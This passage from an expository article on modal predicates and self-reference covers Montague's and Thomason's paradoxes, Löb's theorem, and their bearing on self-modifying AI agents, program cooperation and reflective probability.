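Under this definition, λ is equivalent to ¬□T(⌜λ⌝). Factivity for λ now takes two steps, from □T(⌜λ⌝) to T(⌜λ⌝) and then to λ. Necessitation also takes two, from a proof of λ to a proof of T(⌜λ⌝) and then to □T(⌜λ⌝). The steps that remove or add the box are harmless by themselves. The other two steps are factivity and necessitation for truth, and the short proof shows that no classical theory can have both for all sentences, with or without a box. A theory of truth must restrict one of them anyway, and a restriction that covers λ also blocks the modal paradox.

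The solution therefore depends on the theory of truth. Stern (2015), in *Necessities and Necessary Truths. Proof-theoretically*, uses a theory based on Kripke's. Its logic, first-degree entailment, allows sentences to be neither true nor false, or both. One may always infer T(⌜A⌝) from A, and vice versa. The short proof fails at line 4 because N(⌜λ⌝) may have no truth value, and a sentence without a truth value can imply its own negation without being false. The necessity predicate can then obey counterparts of the laws of S5, one of the strongest of the usual modal logics.

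This approach gives up classical logic. Even "if λ, then λ" is not a theorem, since A → B abbreviates "not A, or B", and "not λ, or λ" has no truth value when λ has none. Stern therefore states the modal laws as rules of inference. One can keep classical logic by weakening factivity to N(⌜A⌝) → T(⌜A⌝), "what is necessary is true", and forbidding the step from T(⌜A⌝) to A in the problem cases. But then "necessarily not true" and "necessarily, its negation is true" need not be equivalent, and possibility may need its own predicate.

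Volker Halbach and Philip Welch showed in 2009 that, in suitable possible-worlds models, replacing the necessity predicate N by □T, a necessity operator combined with a truth predicate, never changes whether a sentence is true. They concluded that the necessity predicate is dispensable, because the operator and the truth predicate together recover all its expressive power. A critic who distrusts possible worlds could ignore that argument, so Stern proves that whatever one can derive in the theory of the predicate, one can also derive in the theory of the operator after the same replacement.

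Stern points out that the result also supports the opposite conclusion. Some philosophers want a predicate for reasons other than expressive power. For instance, they may think that belief is a relation between a person and a proposition, and want necessity to have a similar grammar. For them, the translation shows that a workable theory of the predicate exists. The theorem shows that anyone who accepts a truth predicate and a box already has a necessity predicate, but it does not favour either side.

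### Possible worlds for a predicate

Possible-worlds semantics did much to establish the treatment of necessity as an operator. In 2003, Halbach, Hannes Leitgeb and Welch investigated how far the same method works for a predicate when the language keeps arithmetic, the diagonal lemma and classical logic. As with the operator, a frame consists of worlds and a relation that determines which worlds are accessible from each world. The sentence N(⌜A⌝) should be true at a world exactly when A is true at every world accessible from it.

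For the operator, this condition works as a definition because □A is longer than A, so we can settle the truth of shorter sentences at every world before longer ones. This fails for the predicate because N(y) can apply to any sentence, including the one in which it occurs. The condition then becomes a constraint on how N is interpreted, and on some frames no interpretation satisfies it.

The simplest such frame has a single world, which is accessible from itself. There, N(⌜λ⌝) must have the same truth value as λ. But λ is equivalent to ¬N(⌜λ⌝), so the two must also have opposite values.

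Now take a world 0 that sees nothing, a dead end. Every sentence is true at all the worlds that it sees, since there are none, so N(⌜λ⌝) is true at world 0 and λ is false. Let world 1 see only world 0. Since λ is false there, N(⌜λ⌝) is false at world 1 and λ is true. We can continue in this way for as long as we like, and the lecture slides *Possible Worlds* give the resulting pattern:

| World | Sees | N(⌜λ⌝) | λ |
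|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing | true | false |
| 1 | world 0 | false | true |
| 2 | world 1 | true | false |
| 3 | world 2 | false | true |

Even if λ has a consistent value at each world, other sentences may not. If two worlds see only each other, λ can be true at one and false at the other. But the diagonal lemma also supplies a sentence μ equivalent to ¬N(⌜N(⌜μ⌝)⌝). Since two steps along the relation lead back to the starting world, N(⌜N(⌜μ⌝)⌝) has the same value as μ at each world, so μ has no consistent value.

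A frame can fail even if it has no loops. Let the worlds be the natural numbers, and let each see all the larger ones. If λ is true at some world, it must be false at a larger one, so either way λ is false somewhere. It is then true at every larger world. But if it is true at one of these, it must be false at a still larger one, which is a contradiction. *Possible Worlds* calls this the Yablo–Visser paradox. The frame in which each number sees only the next one also fails, but the proof needs a more complicated sentence than λ.

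A frame works for every assignment of truth values to ordinary contingent sentences exactly when it is converse well-founded, meaning that every non-empty set of worlds contains a world that sees no member of the set. In other words, no path from world to world goes on forever, even around a loop. On these frames we can fix the extension of N at the dead ends first and then work back, as in the table.

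We know only in part which frames work for at least one choice of those truth values. According to Laan's summary of the 2003 results, some frames with endless paths have models. In these frames, each world where an endless path begins also has a well-founded part of very large infinite height ahead of it.

Laan proves that no model of this kind makes all instances of factivity true, although closure and necessitation hold in every one. At a dead end, even "0 = 1" counts as necessary, and at world 2 in the table, λ is necessary but false. On the usual view of metaphysical necessity, every world sees itself, since whatever is actually so is possible. No frame in which every world sees itself has a model of this kind. Stern's structureless names and Kripke-style truth-value gaps both allow worlds to see themselves, the first by preventing λ from affecting the modal laws and the second by leaving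 λ without a truth value.

Combining two modal predicates creates further paradoxes. Suppose "is necessary" obeys factivity and necessitation only for sentences that do not contain "is necessary", and "is known" obeys them only for sentences that do not contain "is known". Each set of rules is consistent alone, but Laan shows that together they are inconsistent, using a sentence equivalent to "it is not necessary that this sentence is known". Leon Horsten and Leitgeb found in 2001 that predicates for past and future that obey closure and necessitation cannot satisfy both "what will always be so will at some time be so" and "if something is so, it will always be the case that it was once so".

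## Belief, provability and agents that trust their own reasoning

All the contradictions so far used factivity. Belief is not factive, since people believe falsehoods, but Richmond Thomason showed in "A Note on Syntactical Treatments of Modality" (1980) that a belief predicate is still unsafe if the believer believes that her own beliefs are true.

### A believer who believes everything

Let B(x) mean "she believes x". Thomason's believer is an idealised one, who satisfies four conditions for all sentences A and C:

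1. She accepts arithmetic: B(⌜Q⌝).
2. She reasons logically. She believes every theorem of logic, and if she believes A → C and A, she believes C.
3. She knows what she believes: B(⌜A⌝) → B(⌜B(⌜A⌝)⌝).
4. She believes that her beliefs are true: B(⌜B(⌜A⌝) → A⌝).

Condition 4 is Montague's necessity of factivity with belief in place of necessity, but factivity itself is no longer assumed. Let λ be a fixed point of ¬B(x), a sentence equivalent to "she does not believe λ".

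1. She believes λ ↔ ¬B(⌜λ⌝), because Q proves it and she believes Q and its consequences.
2. She believes B(⌜λ⌝) → λ, by condition 4.
3. She believes λ, because it follows from the sentences in lines 1 and 2 in the same way as in the short proof of Montague's theorem.
4. She believes B(⌜λ⌝), from line 3 by condition 3.
5. She believes ¬B(⌜λ⌝), from lines 1 and 3 by logic.

She now believes a sentence and its negation, and therefore, by logic, every sentence. Her beliefs are inconsistent, but our theory about her remains consistent, because a predicate B that applies to every sentence satisfies all four conditions.

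Condition 4 follows from a stronger form of self-knowledge, although it seems the obvious one to drop, since a modest person expects some of her beliefs to be false. Suppose whenever she does not believe a sentence, she believes that she does not believe it. If she believes A, she also believes B(⌜A⌝) → A, because she believes its second half. If she does not believe A, she believes that B(⌜A⌝) is false, and so again believes the conditional. Condition 4 therefore holds for every A.

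KD45, the usual modal logic of belief, contains both laws of self-knowledge and assumes that beliefs are consistent. It therefore becomes inconsistent if we turn its operator into a predicate and let the believer accept Q. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) starts from a theorem about provability that Martin Löb published in 1955, and shows that KD45 and S5, the usual logic of knowledge, also become inconsistent when self-referential sentences are added to them. The paper proposes weaker axioms for both belief and knowledge.

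### Löb's theorem

The arithmetical formula Prov(⌜A⌝) expresses that Peano arithmetic proves A. It satisfies necessitation and closure. Peano arithmetic also proves a third law, Prov(⌜A⌝) → Prov(⌜Prov(⌜A⌝)⌝), the counterpart of Thomason's condition 3.

Each instance of factivity, Prov(⌜A⌝) → A, is true, since Peano arithmetic proves only truths. But by Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic can prove such an instance only if it also proves A.

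For the proof, suppose that Peano arithmetic proves Prov(⌜A⌝) → A, and let ψ be a fixed point that amounts to "if this sentence is provable, then A":

ψ ↔ (Prov(⌜ψ⌝) → A).

1. Prov(⌜ψ → (Prov(⌜ψ⌝) → A)⌝), from the fixed point by necessitation.
2. Prov(⌜ψ⌝) → (Prov(⌜Prov(⌜ψ⌝)⌝) → Prov(⌜A⌝)), from 1 by closure, used twice.
3. Prov(⌜ψ⌝) → Prov(⌜Prov(⌜ψ⌝)⌝), by the third law.
4. Prov(⌜ψ⌝) → Prov(⌜A⌝), from 2 and 3.
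5. Prov(⌜ψ⌝) → A, from 4 and the supposition.
6. ψ, from 5 and the fixed point.
7. Prov(⌜ψ⌝), from 6 by necessitation.
8. A, from 5 and 7.

Conversely, if Peano arithmetic proves A, it trivially proves Prov(⌜A⌝) → A. So it proves factivity for its own theorems and for no other sentences. Löb was answering Leon Henkin's question of whether a sentence H that asserts its own provability, H ↔ Prov(⌜H⌝), is provable. The right-to-left direction of this equivalence is factivity for H, so H is provable, and therefore true.

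Löb's theorem explains why provability avoids Montague's contradiction. The short proof uses factivity for λ, which here is the Gödel sentence, provably equivalent to ¬Prov(⌜λ⌝). By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves that instance of factivity only if it proves λ, which would make it inconsistent. The short proof therefore fails at its second line. The same reasoning applied to 0 = 1 gives Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Factivity for 0 = 1 amounts to ¬Prov(⌜0 = 1⌝), which states that Peano arithmetic is consistent. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, it does not prove 0 = 1, so it cannot prove this statement either.

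We can add all the missing instances of factivity as new axioms. The resulting theory proves factivity for provability in Peano arithmetic, but it does not prove every instance of factivity for its own provability predicate.

On transitive frames, Löb's theorem in operator form, □(□A → A) → □A, is valid exactly when the frame is converse well-founded. Converse well-foundedness also guarantees that a necessity predicate has a possible-worlds model on the frame.

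Löb's theorem constrains a believer more than Thomason's does. Suppose that she satisfies the three laws above and believes that she does. Then she cannot regard herself as reliable on a question and leave the question open. For example, if she believes "if I believe that it will rain tomorrow, it will", she must also believe that it will rain tomorrow.

### Minds, machines and mathematical belief

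J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that a human mind can do things no machine can. Suppose a machine could list all the mathematical sentences a certain person accepts. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, some true sentence does not follow from them. But she can go through Gödel's reasoning, see that this sentence is true and accept it, so it does follow from what she accepts after all.

In *Gödel, Mechanism, Paradox* (2025), the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objected that Lucas assumes we can reason coherently about our own mathematical knowledge and belief. The knower paradox gives a reason to doubt this, since a person who follows its proof from premises she seems to know does not come to know the conclusion by doing so. If following a proof from known premises does not always produce knowledge, Lucas cannot assume that following Gödel's reasoning does.

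A reader's comment of April 2026 suggests that this case is just the liar paradox again. The property "is a true sentence, and the sky is blue" is factive, so we can construct a sentence equivalent to "this sentence does not have that property" and prove it as before. The sentence is then true but lacks the property, which implies that the sky is not blue. This argument has the same form as the knower paradox but does not involve knowledge. Schwarz accepts that paradoxes about factive notions are unsurprising, and gives this as one reason for being interested in belief.

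The argument about belief uses Löb's theorem. Suppose that a computer could list someone's mathematical beliefs, and that these beliefs are consistent with Peano arithmetic. Let BC(x) mean that x follows, in Peano arithmetic, from sentences that she believes. This formula satisfies the three laws for provability. The sentence ¬BC(⌜0 = 1⌝) means that no contradiction follows from her beliefs, and by Löb's theorem it cannot be a consequence of them. So she does not believe it, and it seems to follow that nobody can consistently believe that their own mathematical beliefs are consistent. Schwarz adds that a computer need not be able to list the beliefs. It is enough that whenever she believes a sentence, she believes that she believes it.

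The same reader pointed out a gap in the last step. Someone could have 0 = 0 as her only mathematical belief and also believe that her mathematical beliefs are consistent. The second belief is about her, and she need not have any belief about the arithmetical sentence ¬BC(⌜0 = 1⌝). She may even be unable to write it down. If BC contains a list of the code numbers of her beliefs, the code number of ¬BC(⌜0 = 1⌝) is normally larger than every number on the list, so the sentence is not one of her beliefs.

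Schwarz conceded the gap on 19 April 2026 but still suspected a real paradox. Without a premise connecting the ordinary belief to the arithmetical sentence, the argument only applies Gödel's second theorem to a set of sentences that someone happens to believe. The objection to Lucas based on the knower paradox does not depend on this premise.

### An agent that approves its successor

Schwarz cites both Montague and Thomason. Research on artificial agents that reason about themselves took its problem from Löb's theorem instead. But it shares Montague's mechanism, in which a fixed point turns trust in one's own conclusions into a contradiction.

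The central model comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Marcello Herreshoff, in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013). In its simplest form, an agent takes an action only if it can prove, in some theory T, that the action achieves its goal. One possible action is to build a successor that follows the same rule with a theory U. The agent may not be able to foresee what the successor will do, but it knows that the successor will act only on proofs in U. To approve the successor, it must therefore prove for every action b:

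If U proves that b achieves the goal, then b achieves the goal.

This is factivity for U. If U is the agent's own theory T, then by Löb's theorem the agent can prove the conditional only for actions that it can already prove will achieve the goal. The agent would have to check every action of the successor in advance, which defeats the purpose of building a successor that can work out more than the agent can. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

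The agent can approve a successor with a weaker theory. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic, and let each later theory add factivity for the one before it. An agent with T₃ can approve a successor with T₂, which can approve one with T₁, and so on, but each generation can prove less than the last. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid the obstacle, but they say these only partly solve the underlying puzzle about rational self-trust. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) describes the two dangers as "inconsistency or conservatism". An agent that proves its own theory sound is inconsistent, and one that insists on such a proof must turn down improvements that would be safe.

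One can object that the obstacle results from defining trust as proof. People rely on their own reasoning without proving it sound, and they accept a colleague's proof after checking it. Similarly, an agent could treat the soundness of T as an assumption about how its logic relates to the world, without making it a theorem of T. It would then accept a proof in T from any source.

The reply is that changing the definition of trust helps only if the decision rule changes too. If the assumption does not affect the agent's decisions, the agent still refuses to build the successor. If it does, the agent in effect reasons with a stronger theory, T plus the assumption, so it can trust a successor that uses T but not one that makes the same assumption about itself. A defender of the objection can say that the successor need only produce proofs in T, which is enough for a single act of delegation.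 But the successor cannot then delegate as its maker did, and over several generations the theories become weaker, as before.

### When Löb's theorem helps

The same theorem can also make cooperation possible. In one example, two programs play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each gains by defecting. Each program reads the other's code, searches for a proof of at most k symbols that the other will cooperate, and defects unless it finds one. If the programs are identical, each one's cooperation seems to depend circularly on the other's.

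But the theory in which they search can prove that if there is a short proof that they cooperate, they will find it and cooperate. This is the hypothesis of Löb's theorem, so they do cooperate. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) makes the argument precise with a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length, following work by Andrew Critch and colleagues. The copies cooperate whenever k is large enough. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists as an open problem how much longer the proof of the conclusion must be than the proof of the hypothesis. A solution would show how large k has to be. The circularity is harmless here because a proof that the programs will cooperate makes them cooperate, whereas a proof that an action achieves a goal does not make the action achieve it.

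### Probabilities instead of proofs

An agent might avoid the obstacle by using probabilities instead of proofs. Closure, one of the laws in Löb's proof, fails for any standard of belief short of certainty. If A and A → C each have a probability of 90%, C may have a probability of only 80%.

MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced a result by Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, and described it as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. A language cannot contain its own truth predicate, but it can contain a symbol P for the probabilities that an agent assigns to the sentences of that language, including sentences about P. The agent's probabilities obey the usual laws, and they also satisfy a reflection principle for all rational numbers a and b:

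if a < P(⌜A⌝) < b, then P(⌜a < P(⌜A⌝) < b⌝) = 1.

The agent is certain that each of its probabilities lies within any open interval that in fact contains it. An open interval leaves out its endpoints, and the result depends on this. Let G be a sentence equivalent to the statement that its own probability is less than one half:

G ↔ P(⌜G⌝) < 1/2.

- Suppose that P(⌜G⌝) is less than 1/2. By the reflection principle, the agent is certain that it is. But that statement is equivalent to G, so P(⌜G⌝) = 1, which contradicts the supposition.
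- Suppose that P(⌜G⌝) is greater than 1/2. Then the agent is certain that it is, and so certain that G is false. Hence P(⌜G⌝) = 0, again a contradiction.

The only remaining value is 1/2. The agent is then certain that P(⌜G⌝) lies between 0.49 and 0.51, between 0.499 and 0.501, and so on. But it cannot be certain that P(⌜G⌝) is exactly 1/2, because then it would be certain that G is false. It assigns probability 1/2 to the statement that P(⌜G⌝) is below 1/2 by less than any positive fraction one can name.

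A sentence λ equivalent to P(⌜λ⌝) < 1 causes a more serious problem. If λ's probability were less than 1, the agent would be certain of that and therefore certain of λ, which would make the probability 1. So the probability must be 1, and λ is false. The agent is thus certain of a falsehood about its own certainty, so probability 1 is not factive.

Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2022), in *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability*, begin from what they call the Kaplan–Montague paradox and give up factivity, because they see no reason why certainty should guarantee truth. A rational person may be certain of something she has just observed, although it is not a necessary truth. They keep necessitation, so every theorem has probability 1. They show that adding the axiom that if A has probability 1, then the statement that A has probability 1 also has probability 1, would make the theory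 inconsistent.

The proof uses λ again. Suppose that λ has probability 1. By the new axiom, the agent is certain that λ has probability 1, which implies that λ is false. So ¬λ also has probability 1, which the laws of probability forbid. Hence λ does not have probability 1. This conclusion is equivalent to λ, so the theory proves λ, and by necessitation λ has probability 1, which is a contradiction.

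This is close to Thomason's argument, but it requires the agent's certainties to be consistent instead of requiring the agent to believe that its beliefs are true. Cieśliński and colleagues also show that their theory cannot consistently prove "whatever this theory proves has probability 1", although the rule of necessitation gives each theorem probability 1. In one response, *How to express self-referential probability*, by Catrin Campbell-Moore, adopts Stern's proposal for the necessity predicate and uses a truth predicate to state the laws about an agent's knowledge of its own probabilities.

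The 2013 result has a similar limit. The agent's probabilities satisfy the reflection principle, but the agent may not believe that they do. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves that an agent satisfying the principle must give probability zero to the combined claim that its probabilities are coherent and that they satisfy an internal version of the principle. The agent therefore cannot start with a small confidence in this claim and learn to rely on it, as had been hoped, because it cannot update on a claim to which it gives probability zero. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) accordingly treats probabilistic reflection as only a partial way around the Löbian obstacle.

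### Logical induction

Christiano and colleagues proved that suitable probabilities exist but did not show how to compute them. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues gave an algorithm that assigns probabilities to all the sentences of a formal language and improves them day by day. They treat the probability of a sentence as the market price of a share that pays one dollar if the sentence is true. Their criterion is, roughly, that no trader using an efficiently computable strategy and risking a limited amount can make unlimited profits.

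This criterion also determines how the algorithm prices sentences like G. For each day n, let Gₙ be equivalent to the statement that the price of Gₙ on day n is below 50 cents. If the prices stayed clearly below 50 cents, these sentences would be true and a trader could profit by buying them. If the prices stayed clearly above 50 cents, the sentences would be false and a trader could profit by selling them. The prices therefore approach 50 cents as n increases. By similar arguments, the algorithm learns to estimate its own current probabilities accurately and to trust its future probabilities more than its present ones. It also learns to expect no contradiction among proofs of any given computable length, even though the underlying theory cannot prove its own consistency.

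These guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is. Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It also does not make decisions, so an agent could not use it alone to decide whether to build a successor.

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, address that question with a different definition of trust, in which one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. They note, following Stuart Armstrong, that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, and they study agents that choose whatever they expect to have the best results. Their first theorem concerns an agent that chooses its responses to all possible situations in a single calculation. If only its outward behaviour affects the results, it never strictly prefers to modify itself,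 because some plan without self-modification produces the same behaviour.

Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because the agent has settled everything in advance and never has to trust a later decision that it cannot predict. Their second theorem concerns an agent that decides one action at a time. They assume that if another plan is at least as good overall as the agent's own, the agent rates each action in that plan at least as highly as the one it would take. They describe this as "a bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good". They then try narrower assumptions about how the agent evaluates its own choices, and present all these results as sketches.
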